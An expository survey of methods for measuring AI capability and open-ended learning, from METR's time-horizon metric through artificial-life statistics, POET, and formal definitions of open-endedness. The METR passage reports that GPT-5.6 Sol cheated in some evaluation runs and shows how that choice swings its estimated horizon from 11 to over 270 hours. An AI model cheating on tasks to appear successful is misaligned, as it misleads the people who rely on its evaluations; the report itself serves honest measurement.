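The index doesn't settle how to weight different tests. It gives each model one number, which works well if abilities rise together. If they don't, that number depends on which tests people happen to have written, and they have written far more tests of things a computer can mark than of things it can't.

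METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human time. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates how long they would need, and then lets a model attempt the same tasks. If a task takes a person time t, METR fits the model's chance of success with the curve

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 88% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 12% chance on an eight-hour one. Its chance is 80% or higher only on tasks of about 46 minutes or less. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, and the model may be much faster.

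Hours mean more to most readers than points on an index, and the scale has no maximum. But measuring in hours requires long tasks, which are expensive to write and to time, and METR has few that would take a person more than a working day. It also requires agreement on what counts as success. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

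METR did not regard these figures as robust, and the two larger ones far exceed the length of most of its tasks. Someone who wants to know which jobs they can safely hand over to the model should count a cheated run as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating might prefer to leave such runs out, but that would overstate its ability if it cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the curve, but it wouldn't settle which of these abilities the score should measure.

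### Scoring the improvement itself

Chollet's idea suggests another possibility, which is to score how much a system improves with experience instead of how well it performs. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if an engineer has to redesign the harness for each new task, the engineer is the one who has learned. They therefore had language models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Each model played five games with its harness, read the records and revised the code, and then did the same once more. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games, and defined the adaptation gap as

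G = (gain on the five practice games) − (gain on the 20 other games)

A learner that only patches the failures it has seen will improve much more on the practice games than on others. Over 27 runs, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the others, a gap of 5.62. The 95% interval for the gain on the other games ran from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have brought no real improvement there on average. Some of the models' first harnesses were already very good, and scores across all versions ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Evidently, a model that can build a good game-player can't necessarily improve it.

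The models also never went back to an earlier version, even when a revision had made things worse. If they had kept the version that did best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.53 points.

All 25 games came from the same public set, so the experiment measures transfer between games of one kind, not from games to an unrelated task such as cooking. Measuring gains also favours systems that start with low scores. A system that goes from 20% to 60% has improved more than one that goes from 90% to 95%, but few people would call it more intelligent, and a system near the top has little room to improve. Lehmann and Vahdati report the gain alongside the final score and the resources used to reach it.

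## Can open-ended learning itself be measured?

Lehmann and Vahdati scored two rounds of improvement on one kind of game. Open-ended learning is supposed to keep producing new abilities or discoveries without a fixed end point, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that learning is open-ended. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms and let them evolve, faced this problem decades ago. Their programs tended to settle into a fixed state or repeat the same cycle, whereas life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years.

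### Counting what survives

One early solution was to count how long each new form lasts. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) defined two statistics of this kind. In the simplest version, each species has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. The cumulative activity is the sum of the counters, and the mean activity is that sum divided by the number of species. Three species that have lasted 100, 40 and 10 steps have a cumulative activity of 150 and a mean activity of 50.

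A species can also last through luck. Researchers therefore run a "shadow" of the simulation that is identical except that it selects organisms at random. Only species that outlast those in the shadow count as adaptive successes. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) combined the mean with the number of species and the rate of new successes to define three classes of evolution. In the first there are no adaptive successes, in the second they keep coming but the other statistics stay within limits, and in the third the growth has no limit. The fossil record fell into the third class, but Echo, a well-known simulation by the computer scientist John Holland, did not.

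A simulated world called Geb later became the first artificial system to pass the test for unbounded evolution, and its developer took this as a reason to look for weaknesses in the test. One weakness is that the statistics show whether new species keep establishing themselves, but not whether they can do anything harder than their predecessors could. Bedau's papers applied the statistics to simulated organisms and fossils. To apply them to a language model, someone would first have to decide what corresponds to a species.

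### Counting challenges met

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) used a measure that accounts for difficulty. The paper improved POET, the system that breeds obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers, and measured its progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if, when created, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far, including retired ones, and if some walker eventually solves it. The first condition prevents the count from rising when the system forgets a skill and learns it again, and the second excludes impossible courses.

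POET also needs a way to tell whether a course is new. The original version compared hand-picked numbers such as the height of the stumps. Enhanced POET compares how the walkers rank on each course. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground and are scored 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course full of stumps, C comes first because it walks with one leg raised, and A comes last. The two lists of scores, (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0, 0.5), are √2, or about 1.41, apart. A slightly rougher course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from the flat one, so it doesn't count as new.

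The researchers ran each version five times. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because it describes each course with a few numbers, which can represent only a limited range of courses. Enhanced POET generates its courses with small networks like the ones behind Picbreeder, which can produce any shape of ground. Its count rose almost in a straight line for 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn. Wang and colleagues expect it to flatten eventually, because such a walker could physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

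The later courses seem to have been harder, since walkers trained directly on them did much worse than walkers trained directly on courses from early in the runs, but ANNECS gives every course equal weight. The count also depends on where the designers set "too easy" and "too hard", so it can compare two versions of POET but not POET with a system that writes software. Wang and colleagues used it only on walkers. It might carry over to a language model that invents its own exercises, as in *Absolute Zero*, if someone found an equally general way to tell which exercises are new.

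### New to whom?

ANNECS works only for systems that produce separate tasks. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, define open-endedness more generally. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still go on to produce something the observer regards as new. A learning problem is open-ended if the learner's goals come from such a process. This differs from continual learning, in which the best agents never stop changing. For example, an agent that forgets its summer skills every winter has to keep changing, but it may never learn anything it didn't once know.

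This definition alone includes some trivial cases. Counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on provides new goals forever. So does travelling at 5 km/h, then 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards a top speed of 10. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that a demanding observer could require the goals to be "interestingly new", or require the process to produce new kinds of goal as well. They accept that the new kinds could also be trivial.

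The paper also points out that checking whether an agent keeps learning forever would mean waiting forever. Every definition of learning without end has this problem. Enhanced POET's results, for instance, are consistent with a count that stops rising at iteration 70,000. The paper contributes definitions and draws no conclusions about any current language model.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that the new things must make sense to someone who has seen the earlier ones. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as inventions, research papers or successive versions of a policy. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions,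 where E means the expected value:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that, for someone who stops learning now, a more surprising artifact always lies further ahead. The second means that seeing more of the series always makes a given artifact easier to predict. These errors fit both conditions:

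| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

White noise on a screen doesn't meet both conditions, novelty and learnability. It is learnable at first, because an observer who doesn't know the odds can improve by estimating them. Once the observer knows the odds, the noise is no longer novel, because no future frame is expected to be more surprising than any other. If somebody keeps switching the screen to a new set of odds, each switch may bring a surprise, but the noise isn't learnable, because earlier sets don't help to predict the next one.

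A repeating pattern also fails. Once an observer has worked out that a sequence repeats "01", they can predict every later digit without error, so no digit is more surprising than the last. Counting upwards, one of Sigaud's trivial cases, fails for the same reason.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, treating the policies it produced during training as its artifacts. Professionals would have thought many of its winning moves unlikely, which makes the policies novel. People who study its play win more often against it, which suggests that the policies are learnable, but further training kept producing policies that could beat those people. This is reasonable evidence, although the definition requires a smaller prediction error, which isn't the same as a better win rate. AlphaGo also can't stay open-ended forever, since Go has a best way to play, but under the definition a system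 can be open-ended over a limited period. Another DeepMind system, AdA, learned tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion variants, and its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended for any observer able to model that collection. Such an observer can learn the same patterns the model learned, and after that only randomness is left. The researchers didn't test this by measuring anyone's prediction errors. Their argument doesn't cover a model whose data keep changing, for example because it trains on its own checked answers to new problems. They accept that developers periodically retrain models on new data, and that a model might combine ideas in an open-ended way if something outside it checked the results.

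Researchers have suggested three ways to measure open-endedness in practice. People could rate how novel and learnable a system's products are, a language model could do the rating, or a separate program could learn to predict the products while researchers record its errors. The third would be the most direct test for a current model, but the result might depend on which program they choose.

### Why the observer matters

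Observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended because they know different things and can learn different things. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in AlphaZero. An average player would find it novel at first but would eventually be unable to learn from it because its style would be too strange. The judgment also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order may find it open-ended until they start to forget. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, so having read more articles no longer helps.

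The observer's measure of error also determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. The observer must choose this measure without knowing the system. Otherwise, they could ignore what the system produces and invent their own series that meets both conditions.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, which means doing a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match. Individuals and societies gain knowledge by open-ended invention, so a system without this ability would lack something people have. Hughes and colleagues doubt that training on more human text would provide the ability, because people seldom keep a full record of how they reached their ideas. They expect the fastest route to be a language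 model that forms hypotheses, tests them and builds on the results, as scientists do.

The argument that such a system must be able to invent is convincing, but it fits awkwardly with the definition. If nobody can follow a system's inventions, those inventions are no longer learnable for people. The system would then stop being open-ended to human observers just as it became most clearly superhuman. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat it as a safety issue. They want developers to build only systems that help people keep up, because people can't oversee what they don't understand.

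### Novelty without improvement

The two conditions also set no minimum for how much each artifact must add. For example, an error of 1 − 2^(−(T − t)) meets both, because it rises with T and falls with t. But this error never reaches 1, however far ahead the observer predicts.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. For example, a restaurant could fold its napkins in ever more elaborate ways. Each design would surprise the guests, and regulars would find it easier to predict than newcomers would, but the food would stay the same. Zhu and Van Roy want to count only information that helps an agent earn more reward.

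They work with bandits, a simple kind of environment named after slot machines. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on later steps. The agent doesn't know θ, the facts that determine how much each action pays on average. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to expect a reward of at least ρ:

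B(ρ) = min I(θ; A)

Here A is the agent's action, and the minimum is over all ways of choosing A that give an expected reward of at least ρ. The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts. (Strictly, the definition uses an infimum, since the exact minimum may not exist.)

Suppose one of eight buttons gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and each button is equally likely to be the rewarding one. Pressing a button at random gives an expected reward of 1/8 and requires no information.

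| Expected reward | Least information needed, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.08 |

The last value is log 8, or about 2.08 nats. This is the maximum for any set of eight actions, because it is enough information to specify which action to take. The limit holds even if the agent learns far more. For example, if each button gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 with infinitely many decimal places, one press reveals an infinite amount of information about θ, but the agent can use at most 2.08 nats of it to choose a button.

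An environment is open-ended only if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent growing at least in proportion to time. More precisely, the average bit-equivalent of the rewards the agent expects over the first T steps must be at least c · T for some positive constant c, once T is large enough. If the bit-equivalent were 0.1 nats times the number of steps taken so far, the average would be about 0.05T nats, which meets this condition. With eight buttons, the average can't exceed 2.08 nats however long the agent plays.

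An infinite number of buttons isn't enough either if their values are independent draws from the same distribution. After T plays, an agent has tried at most T buttons, so identifying the best of them takes at most log T nats, which is only about 13.8 nats after a million plays.

### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16% of the values are positive. At every step the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. An agent that knew the values of 100 switches would turn on only those with positive values and expect a reward of about 8.3, or about 16.7 if it knew 200. There are always more switches, so the agent can always increase its expected reward by learning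 more. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward takes at least 2 nats of information.

Thompson sampling fails in this environment. At each step it draws a plausible value for every switch, given the results so far, and acts as if those values were correct. The draw for an untried switch is positive 16% of the time, and there are infinitely many untried switches, so it would have to turn on infinitely many, which isn't allowed. Restricting it to a large finite number doesn't solve the problem. Among 1,000 untried switches it turns on about 159, and each still has an expected value of −1 because its draw is only a guess. The expected loss is therefore about 159, and it grows with the number of switches included.

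Permanently restricting the agent to a few switches makes learning safe but caps the bit-equivalent. With 100 switches, it can't exceed 100 · log 2, or about 69 nats. Zhu and Van Roy instead widen the range gradually. The agent uses Thompson sampling on a few switches, then on about twice as many for twice as long, and so on. They prove that this achieves the required linear growth, and that no agent's bit-equivalent can grow faster than linearly in this environment.

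In another version, the reward is always between 0 and 1, but each step closer to 1 takes more knowledge. An expected reward of 0.99 takes at least 7.8 nats of knowledge, and one of 0.999 takes at least 12.4. Someone who watched only the reward might conclude that learning had nearly stopped.

Zhu and Van Roy's results are all theoretical, and their definition so far covers only bandits. The next step they name is to extend it to environments that change or that an agent's actions alter. The measure also misses discoveries that take computation instead of information. An agent that knows the rules of Go has no more information to gain about the game, so the bit-equivalent of perfect play is zero, although AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to play well. The same would apply to proving theorems from known axioms. Epiplexity avoids this problem by limiting the learner's computing power.

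### A reward for the measure, if not for the learner

The bit-equivalent requires a reward, because without one no piece of information is more useful than another. On this definition, then, open-endedness requires a standard of what is better. But that standard is used to evaluate the learner and needn't be its training objective. A learner driven by curiosity could do well on this measure if its discoveries also helped it earn the reward.

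The insatiable bandit also shows that a fixed objective needn't end learning. Its reward formula never changes, yet there is always more to learn because no finite set of switches is best. This doesn't address Stanley and Lehman's complaint that an ambitious objective misleads a search. The bandit's reward doesn't mislead the search, since finding one good switch never makes it harder to find the next.

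### What a few operations can generate

All these measures assess what a system produces or earns, whereas *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) examines how the system does so. The paper describes a system by a finite set P of basic operations and concepts, called primitives, and a set C of ways to combine them, such as putting them in sequence or repeating them. The closure L(P, C) is everything the system can build from P and C. For example, 0 and the rule "add 1" generate all the natural numbers.

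One passage of the paper defines open-endedness by whether the closure is infinite, which would make a program that only counts open-ended. Another passage corrects this by making the criterion finding the smallest set of primitives whose closure covers the relevant tasks, rather than size alone. In the paper's example, a Minecraft player that has learned to search, interact and verify could keep that plan in an underwater world and replace walking with swimming, whereas a player that had stored the whole routine as one skill might have to start again.

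They propose several measures, including how often the same primitives recur in unrelated families of tasks and whether a system can handle longer combinations than it was trained on, but they don't apply them to any system. The closest they come to a test on a language model is describing an experiment by Lippl and colleagues, who identified operations such as finding the nearest city in the internal activity of a model that was planning a route. When they injected the corresponding activity while the model was working on another task, such as competition mathematics, its answers reliably showed the same operation. This is good evidence that a language model can contain a reusable operation, but it doesn't show whether the model is gaining new ones.

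Tracking such growth would require a rule for what counts as one primitive. Momennejad and Raileanu list finding the nearest neighbour, computing a distance and making a comparison as three separate primitives. But a system can find the nearest neighbour by computing distances and comparing them, so someone else might count only two. A model that had merely learned to combine those two operations would then appear to have gained a new primitive under Momennejad and Raileanu's count, but not under the alternative.
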